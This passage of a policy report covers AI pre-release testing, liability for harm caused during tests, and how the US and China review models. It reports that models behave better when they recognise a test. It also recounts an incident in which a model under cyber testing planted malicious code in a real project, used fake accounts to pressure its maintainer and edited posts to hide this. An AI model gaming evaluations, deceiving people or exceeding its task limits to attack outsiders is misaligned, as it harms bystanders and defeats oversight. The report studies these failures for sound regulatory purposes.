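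Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. When Anthropic partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the testing organisation Apollo Research, also notes that in Anthropic's results the model misbehaved more as it mentioned tests less.

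Such a gap could make a test almost useless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of tasks when it does not think it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 99% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.08%. If it wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, its rate in use will be 7.6%, which is 95 times the measured rate. Running more trials would make the testers' estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

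Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, suppressed or strengthened this recognition in several models and gave them harmful tasks. In realistic scenarios, the model Qwen3 carried out 20% of the tasks normally and 42% with recognition suppressed. The model QwQ showed the opposite effect, carrying out 36% normally, 29% with recognition suppressed and 56% with it strengthened. A possible explanation is that QwQ complies more readily when a scenario looks like an exercise without real victims. Because the direction of the effect varies between models, a regulator can't correct for it by adding a standard margin to every result.

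Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument* also summarises Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their output mentions that they are in a test. Subtracting internal activity is also crude. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong adjustments made some models return empty or garbled answers, so the disturbance itself may cause part of any change in behaviour.

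A model's comments about tests are not a reliable guide to how much tests affect its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to add a certain kind of label to its code more often in tests than in ordinary work. After they removed every detected mention of a test from its reasoning, the model still added the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points. However, Bharadwaj reports that in work by the research company Goodfire and Britain's AI Security Institute, models that mentioned tests more often also looked safer than they were.

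Together, these studies show that a model's recognition of a test can seriously distort the result, but nobody can yet say by how much for a new model. Some testers have therefore declined to draw conclusions. Anthropic withheld full results on whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail and other crimes in invented scenarios, explaining that "we do not trust it to be representative" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that refused to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often.

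A law that requires a test has to specify what happens when the result is inconclusive. Counting it as a pass would give the easiest requirement to the models best at recognising tests, while counting it as a failure might mean that a developer could never release a model that is in fact safe. A sensible middle course is to allow only a limited release until the developer can produce a more realistic test or a record from supervised use.

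### What imperfect tests still catch

Imperfect tests can still catch serious faults before they hurt anyone. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic continued training and released a later version. Checks on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced this to training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Anthropic also held back the public release of Mythos because of its test results.

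Replaying conversations might also have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed the behaviour before release. They ran this check afterwards and on a fairly common fault, so it does not show that the search would find rare ones.

Even artificial scenarios can point to real dangers. Anthropic (2026) ran simulated tests of misconduct on models from six companies and noted a similar real incident. After a volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

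These cases show that tests can improve a model before release, but not how often they do. Companies choose which successes to publish, and nobody keeps a full list of the faults that tests missed. Even when a test finds faults, the developer may be free to release the model anyway. In OpenAI's simulations of use by its own staff, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but OpenAI still released it. That may have been reasonable if the faults were minor, but with no pass mark, the decision was entirely the company's.

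### Staged release

A regulator can make up for a weak test by approving a system for a few users or places first, and expanding approval only after it has a good record there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a voluntary version of this. The company gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model sometimes worked around restrictions, a behaviour the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and strengthened its monitoring. When it replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious recurrence in the following weeks.

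Staged release limits the damage from common faults, but a small first stage is unlikely to reveal rare ones. Suppose the robot maker places ten home-care robots for 90 days, which gives 900 robot-days. If collisions happen on average once every 600 robot-days, the maker has a 78% chance of seeing at least one. Releasing all 300 robots at once would lead to about 45 collisions over the same 90 days, instead of one or two. But if collisions happen only once every 6,700 robot-days, the chance of seeing one in the first stage is just 13%.

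The first users also take a risk on behalf of everyone who comes later. The law should require the maker to tell them so, supervise the robots closely and be able to stop them at once. Even a small stage can affect outsiders if the system has internet access, as happened in a test by the British AI Security Institute in July 2026.

### Monitoring against a forecast

Monitoring is more useful when the developer has forecast the results. A law could require each application to include a numerical forecast for every important kind of failure, and require the developer to report the real rate later. OpenAI used the same automated graders before and after release, which made the two figures comparable. A regulator could order an investigation if the real rate was more than, say, three times the forecast. Over time, it would also learn which developers' forecasts to trust.

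Lin and colleagues point out that the company running a system usually has the most complete data on it and also an interest in how the results look. The company's choices about what to record can make one system appear safer than another. California's old reports on driverless-car tests counted how often the car's automation disengaged, but companies chose their own routes and conditions, so a low count could simply reflect easy roads. Regulators should be able to inspect the underlying records and should set the definitions before release.

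### Retesting and certificates that expire

Hernandez Delgado models retesting of AI systems on the regulation of British investment funds. The regulator must approve important changes to an authorised fund and can suspend its authorisation. Similarly, a major retraining or a jump in an AI system's abilities would trigger a new review.

It is difficult to decide which changes are important. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between successive models. Changes in users' requests may explain some of this, but OpenAI also altered the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments after release. A law that required retesting only for new models would miss such changes. The law should also cover new tools, instructions and permissions, and changes made by a deployer, such as the care agency's higher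 speed limit. For most of these, a short comparison with the approved version would be enough, followed by a full test if the comparison showed a marked difference.

Even if nobody alters a system, the conditions of its use can change, as when a hospital's patients change or people find new uses for a chatbot. Saparning proposes certificates that expire, which would make the developer show that the old evidence still applies. The EU lets a vehicle maker's safety management certificate last three years, but that would be far too long for a chatbot. Four of OpenAI's models were released and withdrawn in the eight months that Williams and colleagues studied, so six months or a year would be more realistic.

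Frequent renewal is expensive for a small firm, and an old man who relies on a robot to stand up could be hurt if its approval expired because of late paperwork and it stopped working. Renewal should therefore depend mainly on the robot's record in real use, with new tests only where that record is sparse or worrying. If the developer misses the deadline, the regulator could forbid new sales immediately but let existing robots keep operating for a fixed period, unless there is evidence that they are dangerous.

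## Who is liable when the testing itself causes harm?

A test that connects to the outside world can harm people who aren't involved in the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well seven models could break into computer networks. During one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

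### The July 2026 incident

Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most that the models could do. The institute kept the models separate from its own systems, and none of them broke out. But it did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

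Some of the instructions also contained a mistake. Anthropic says they prohibited the intended route, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. That made the task very difficult, if not impossible, to complete within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole cause, because AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

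When the permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 picked a public project that it believed the simulated network used. It submitted a malicious change and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. On 28 July, three days after the models first acted against outsiders, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour.

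AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier.

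### What the replays showed

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the task from just before the attack. They used a program without internet access to imitate the outside world. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

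With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 runs. About four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it said this only when the researchers asked it separately. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training put too much reward on finishing the task, although their evidence for that cause is indirect.

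They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test.

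### Who would have been liable

Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had cost the project's users $10 million. If an AISI employee had deceived the maintainer in the course of his work, AISI would probably have been liable, however carefully it had supervised him. But a model is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong for which its operator is liable. Outside product liability, the users would generally have had to prove that AISI or Anthropic was itself negligent.

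An English case from 1970, *Home Office v Dorset Yacht*, is a useful comparison. Young offenders on a supervised training exercise escaped at night and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the officers in charge could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because damage to nearby boats was a likely result of careless supervision. AISI was similarly supervising something that might do damage if AISI lost control of it. But the duty in the yacht case extended to people in the neighbourhood, and a model on the internet can reach almost anyone, so a court might hesitate to hold a tester liable to every user of the software. English courts also rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

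Foreseeability would be the main dispute. AISI could argue that its settings were common practice, that earlier models had not needed a warning to leave people alone, and that it had not expected behaviour this severe. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. They also usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, rather than every step that led to it. AISI had given models live internet access and switched off their safety filters to see how well they could attack computers. It was foreseeable that one of them might attack the wrong computer. The users' lawyers would certainly quote the *Incident Report*, which concedes that AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

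AISI also controlled most of the test. It chose the internet connection, the instructions and the monitoring, and could end the test at any time. Proving that it caused the harm would be fairly easy, since the model could not have reached the project without the connection. The replays suggest that a clear instruction would probably have prevented the attack too, since 22 of 25 runs stopped when the model had one. That evidence is weaker because the instruction came on top of 16 other additions and the outside world was simulated.

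Anthropic did not choose those conditions, but it had trained the model. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs, while the other six models together did so in 1 of 79. The comparison is rough, since the faulty instructions may not have been spread evenly among the models, but it suggests that both the model's training and the setting contributed. To win against Anthropic, the users would also have had to show that the company acted unreasonably. A developer is normally being careful when it gives a model to an expert government tester, and it can't fix a fault before somebody finds it. The claim would be much stronger if the developer knew that its model had attacked outsiders in another test and didn't warn the tester.

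Responsibility is harder to assign when neither side intends a connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner that left a test connected to the internet. Anthropic's models then gained unauthorised access to real systems. In a later review, Anthropic counted four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, and noted that the model's instructions had described a simulation without internet access. If both firms could have checked the connection and neither did, a court could reasonably find both negligent and hold them jointly and severally liable.

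After these disclosures, no tester can plausibly call such an attack unforeseeable. A laboratory that gave a similar model open internet access in 2027, without watching it live, would be in a much weaker legal position than AISI was in July. The victims might still get nothing if the laboratory belonged to the US government, because federal law bars many claims over officials' policy choices, and a decision about how realistic to make a test might count as such a choice.

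### How different laws treat harm during testing

Under Scherer's proposed statute, AISI's test would have lost its exemption from strict liability if the agency's rules for closed environments forbade networked computers. The users could then have collected the $10 million from AISI or Anthropic without proving that either was careless. This gives testers a strong reason to use an imitation of the internet, which is safer but easier for a model to detect. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's output described the responses it was getting as fabricated in 89% of runs.

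Article 57 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Developers remain liable for any damage they do to third parties, but authorities may not fine them for breaking the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Article 60 covers tests of certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Developers are also liable for damage in these tests, and the people taking part must normally give informed consent.

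Both articles refer to whatever liability law already applies, so neither creates a new right to compensation. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets victims claim without proving fault, but it will often not help them here. It exempts a manufacturer that has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a product still in testing has usually not reached either stage. The victim must then rely on national law, which in Germany generally means proving fault. French law makes people liable without fault for damage done by things in their custody, but how far this applies to software is unsettled.

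Mythos 5 shows how hard it can be to decide whether a product is still in testing. Anthropic had already released the model in June, but AISI tested a version without filters that was not commercially available. If the EU directive had applied to this test in Britain, Anthropic could have argued that this version had never reached the market. An individual who lost his files could have replied that it was the same model with only the filters switched off.

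Consent rules do not close the gap either. If the maker of the home-care robot ran a supervised trial in twenty homes, the client could consent to it, but nobody would have asked the neighbour. Her claim might also be harder to make than in the original case, because the robot would not yet be on the market.

### Whether the law should protect testers

Testers have a good case for protection from liability. An independent laboratory earns a fee and does not share in the profits if a model succeeds. Suppose it charges $200,000 for a realistic test that carries a 1% risk of a $10 million claim. The expected cost of the claim is $100,000, half the fee, so the laboratory may choose an easier test or turn the work down. The public would then know less about the model. AISI's test revealed a serious fault before it hurt anyone, and a less realistic test might have missed it.

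Liability can also discourage testers from disclosing their mistakes. AISI published its own, which helps other laboratories avoid them but would also have helped anyone suing it. US aviation law deals with a similar problem by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims may still use the underlying facts. A law on AI testing could copy that rule.

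The argument against protection is that it moves the $100,000 risk from the laboratory to people who never agreed to the test, such as a volunteer maintaining free software. They cannot take precautions because they do not know that a test is under way. The maintainer was dealing with invented people and had no obvious way to find out who was behind them. A laboratory that pays for none of the damage also has less reason to spend money on containment.

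That last objection is serious because some of the missing precautions cost little compared with the possible damage. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block an action, finer controls on what a model can reach, and checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A law could make these measures binding. It could also require testers to record which model took each action and to tell affected outsiders quickly. AISI did much of this voluntarily when it worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to notify the users the model had contacted.

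The law should protect careful testers from fines and still ensure that everyone they injure is compensated. EU law already requires compensation arrangements, such as insurance, for people hurt by taking part in a drug trial. For AI, the cover would have to include bystanders and pay without proof of fault. The developer should buy it, since it profits from the model and can afford the premium more easily than a small laboratory can. After paying a claim, the insurer could recover the money from a tester that had ignored the containment rules. For a government test like AISI's, the state could provide the cover.

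## How do the United States and China review AI models before release?

No federal law in the United States requires an AI model to pass a test before release. But in the summer of 2026, federal intervention led Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI to delay the full launch of a third. China has required a review since 2023, but only for services offered to the public, and the review mainly covers the content of their answers.

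### The American interventions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

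The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. A model that reaches the threshold becomes subject to the review, but the order does not specify what result would make a model fit for release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although they are commonly described as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else.

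Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied.

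The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out. The German broadcaster DW reports that officials had identified vulnerabilities that could allow misuse. Officials later let a few American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates the letter withdrawing the controls to 30 June, 18 days after they began. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. DW reports that the company had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively.

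Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes these events.

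The administration finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, according to a White House official quoted by Semafor, and arranged to brief companies on it. It did not publish the text. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, needs such access to test American models.

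A separate, voluntary agreement covers the companies' internal controls. Trump and technology executives signed it on 29 September, and under it companies will work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems work as intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

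### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that complying with a government request isn't really voluntary when the official making it can force a company's models off the market. OpenAI agreed to a limited release two weeks after the government had done this to Anthropic, and presumably knew about it.

The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines a licence as an agency permit, certificate, approval "or other form of permission". This can include an approval that nobody calls a licence. But a company needs a licence only if acting without one would break the law, and the events of 2026 differ in whether it would have.

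The June order to Anthropic imposed a licensing requirement. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted it, he announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). However, the order covered only foreigners' access to two named models. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans if it had been able to separate them from foreign users.

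No published rule would have made a full launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June illegal, so the approval on 8 July was not legally a licence. OpenAI still waited 12 days for it. A developer with customers and staff from many countries has good reason to wait too, since an export order could cost it weeks of sales.

The government can stop most important releases, and developers behave accordingly, but the other parts of a licensing system are missing: a statute that requires developers to apply, a published standard, a duty to give reasons and a clear route of appeal. In some ways this is worse for developers than an ordinary licence, because a company that receives an informal request has no formal decision to challenge in court. The public also learns very little. Nobody outside the process knows what requirements GPT-5.6 had to meet between 26 June and 8 July, or whether there were any.

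The government can reasonably defend what it did, because it had just learned that models could find and exploit security flaws on a large scale, and Congress had given it no better tool. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to secrecy and unlimited discretion, which would let a president favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a powerful model. Just Security adds that the largest developers may like this arrangement, because "trusted partner" status could protect them from smaller competitors.

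### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three US states have passed laws specifically about frontier models. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* compares the definitions. The laws mainly address catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

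California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Besides a report before each deployment, it requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

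That last rule can make a developer's voluntary promise legally binding. If a developer's framework says it will not release a model that gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, California can penalise the developer for releasing one. But the developer writes the promise and can later weaken it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than the final law and would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The governor then negotiated changes, and the final law closely follows California's, according to *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026). It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027.

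Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires leading developers to have an independent auditor check each year whether they have followed their own frameworks. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it during negotiations, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction required such an audit when Illinois acted.

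None of the three laws requires a model to pass a test before release. AEI's comparison describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which a company must disclose its risks and buyers judge for themselves. The audit isn't a safety test either. Suppose a framework commits the developer to measuring whether each model can break into a power station's network, but names no result that would stop a release. The model could succeed every time, and the auditor could still truthfully report that the developer had followed its framework.

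The audit is still useful because it gives someone outside the company a reason to look at the underlying records. A law that set a pass mark would also need an outsider to check those records.

### The proposals in Congress

In 2023, a framework from Sen. Blumenthal's office proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced models on conditions that included testing before deployment. Congress did not adopt it. By early December 2026, there were several more proposals at very different stages.

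| Proposal | What exists | Who would test | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Press reports only | In dispute | Yes, with a challenge in federal court |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Bill announced | Independent verification organisations | Yes, because release needs prior approval |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Published text, since revised | Independent verification organisations | Yes |
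| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |

The Senate draft is the least certain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The draft would give companies a duty to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and it would override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

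Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an AI safety framework on 7 October that includes a federal role in testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes it as principles for legislation, so there is no bill text.

The other three proposals would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug regulation, because a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but its regulator could block a dangerous model. Its July text defines catastrophic risk with the same figures as the state laws, harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage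 (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act has the strictest tests. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Models would have to meet government standards before a company deployed them, even internally. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. It also includes new liability for developers.

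Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, which means July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

A deadline for the regulator can let models be released before they have been fully evaluated. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose CAISI can finish four evaluations a month and developers submit six. Two models would be released each month without a completed evaluation, and the shortfall would grow as developers released more. Without any deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a safe model indefinitely, so adequate staffing matters more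 than the choice of deadline.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which makes the bills that rely on independent testing more likely to pass. The bills would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

Some developers want a statute too. Just Security reports that around the time of the executive order, an OpenAI executive told Politico the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations. After the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, Anthropic said it supported letting officials stop dangerous releases if a statute set out a clear and fair procedure, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

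### The limits on what the government can require

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but generally needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to bind a private company. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because he had no such authority. Executive Order 14409 cites no specific statute. Just Security concludes that courts would quickly block any attempt to make the review mandatory on that basis.

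The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already provides a statutory basis for export controls. Congress exempted decisions under that act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its usual route to judicial review. This exemption helps explain how the Commerce Department could act against Anthropic by private letter. A company could still argue that such an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the 2018 act. Export controls concern foreign access to technology, so they would be poorly suited to regulating products built and used within the United States, such as a home-care robot made and used in Ohio.

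A new regulator without that exemption would have to work more slowly. It would normally publish each proposed rule, invite comments, answer the important ones and explain its decision, which often takes more than a year. A court could also strike down a rule it found arbitrary. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including those for licensing the outside verifiers. A model may stay in use for only a few months, so even 180 days is a long time.

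An agency that wants to suspend a licence must usually warn the holder in writing and give it a chance to comply, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. If a similar rule had applied in June, Anthropic might have been able to fix the problem before its customers lost access, though the Commerce Department could have argued that the danger was too urgent to wait.

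Developers could also challenge an approval requirement under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that there was no prompt review of their decisions by a judge. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new ruling, so the decision is not binding. But the same objections would apply fairly well to the order against Anthropic if a court treated a model as speech.

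Model weights are probably harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, while nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the code was speech but found that the law targeted what the program did. The government could defend a requirement to test whether a model can break into computer networks in the same way. The developer's best reply would be that it publishes weights so that other researchers can study them, and that an approval requirement stops this communication before it happens.

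US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that they were. Even so, a rule that made release depend on a model's political opinions would be hard to defend as constitutional, because courts are most hostile to laws that favour one viewpoint. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could impose such a condition, and a secret review makes it harder to detect.

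### China's assessment and filing system

China openly tests AI models for political content. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this requirement applies to most public chatbots. The measures do not cover a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

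In China, the developer first tests its service or hires an outside assessor to do so. It then submits the results, along with information about its training data and safeguards, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials review the file and test the model with their own questions. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the national CAC, which makes the final decision and publishes a list of approved services. The list had 302 entries by the end of 2024. A company that builds an app on a model already on the list can usually register locally through a simpler process.

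A technical document issued in February 2024 sets out the test, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, but also terrorism and pornography;
- discrimination;
- commercial wrongdoing, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy;
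- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses, such as medical advice.

The developer must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. Finally, they ask at least 300 ordinary questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The ordinary questions include some about Chinese politics and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive subject.

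The training data must also pass a review. Reviewers read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% of the items must be acceptable. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the developer should not use that source.

These numbers are large enough to detect common faults. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 12% of such questions would fail the 1,000-question test about 97% of the time, while one that does so for 8% would pass about 99% of the time. But the test allows 100 bad answers, which is far too many if even one could help somebody make a weapon. The developer also writes the question bank, so it can easily train the model for the test. The officials' own questions are therefore an important check.

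The 2024 document mentions more extreme dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. It tells developers to pay attention to these dangers but sets no test for them. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published a broader AI safety framework that discusses loss of human control, but it isn't binding.

China's system raises the same licensing question as the American one. Chinese law distinguishes a filing, which in principle only informs the authorities, from an administrative licence, which gives permission. Ministries generally cannot create new licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are rules of this kind, issued by the CAC and six other agencies, so the procedure is formally a filing. But officials examine the service, can reject the application and can order an unregistered service to stop, so in practice it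 works as a licence. The national standard is formally only recommended, but a developer that ignored it would have little chance of approval.

### How the two systems compare

China reviews AI models mainly to control what the public reads, while the United States reviews them for national security, above all to find out whether a model could help someone attack computer systems. Each review therefore leaves out much of what the other covers. A Chinese chatbot could pass all the published content tests even if its underlying model was very good at breaking into networks. An American model could go through the federal review and still give dangerous medical advice, which the executive order does not address.

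The American framework can also apply earlier than the Chinese review, before even a few trusted companies have the model. This suits dangers that begin as soon as anyone can use it. The Chinese review applies when a service is offered to the public, which suits dangers that depend on how many people see an answer, but it does not address risks from models in private use.

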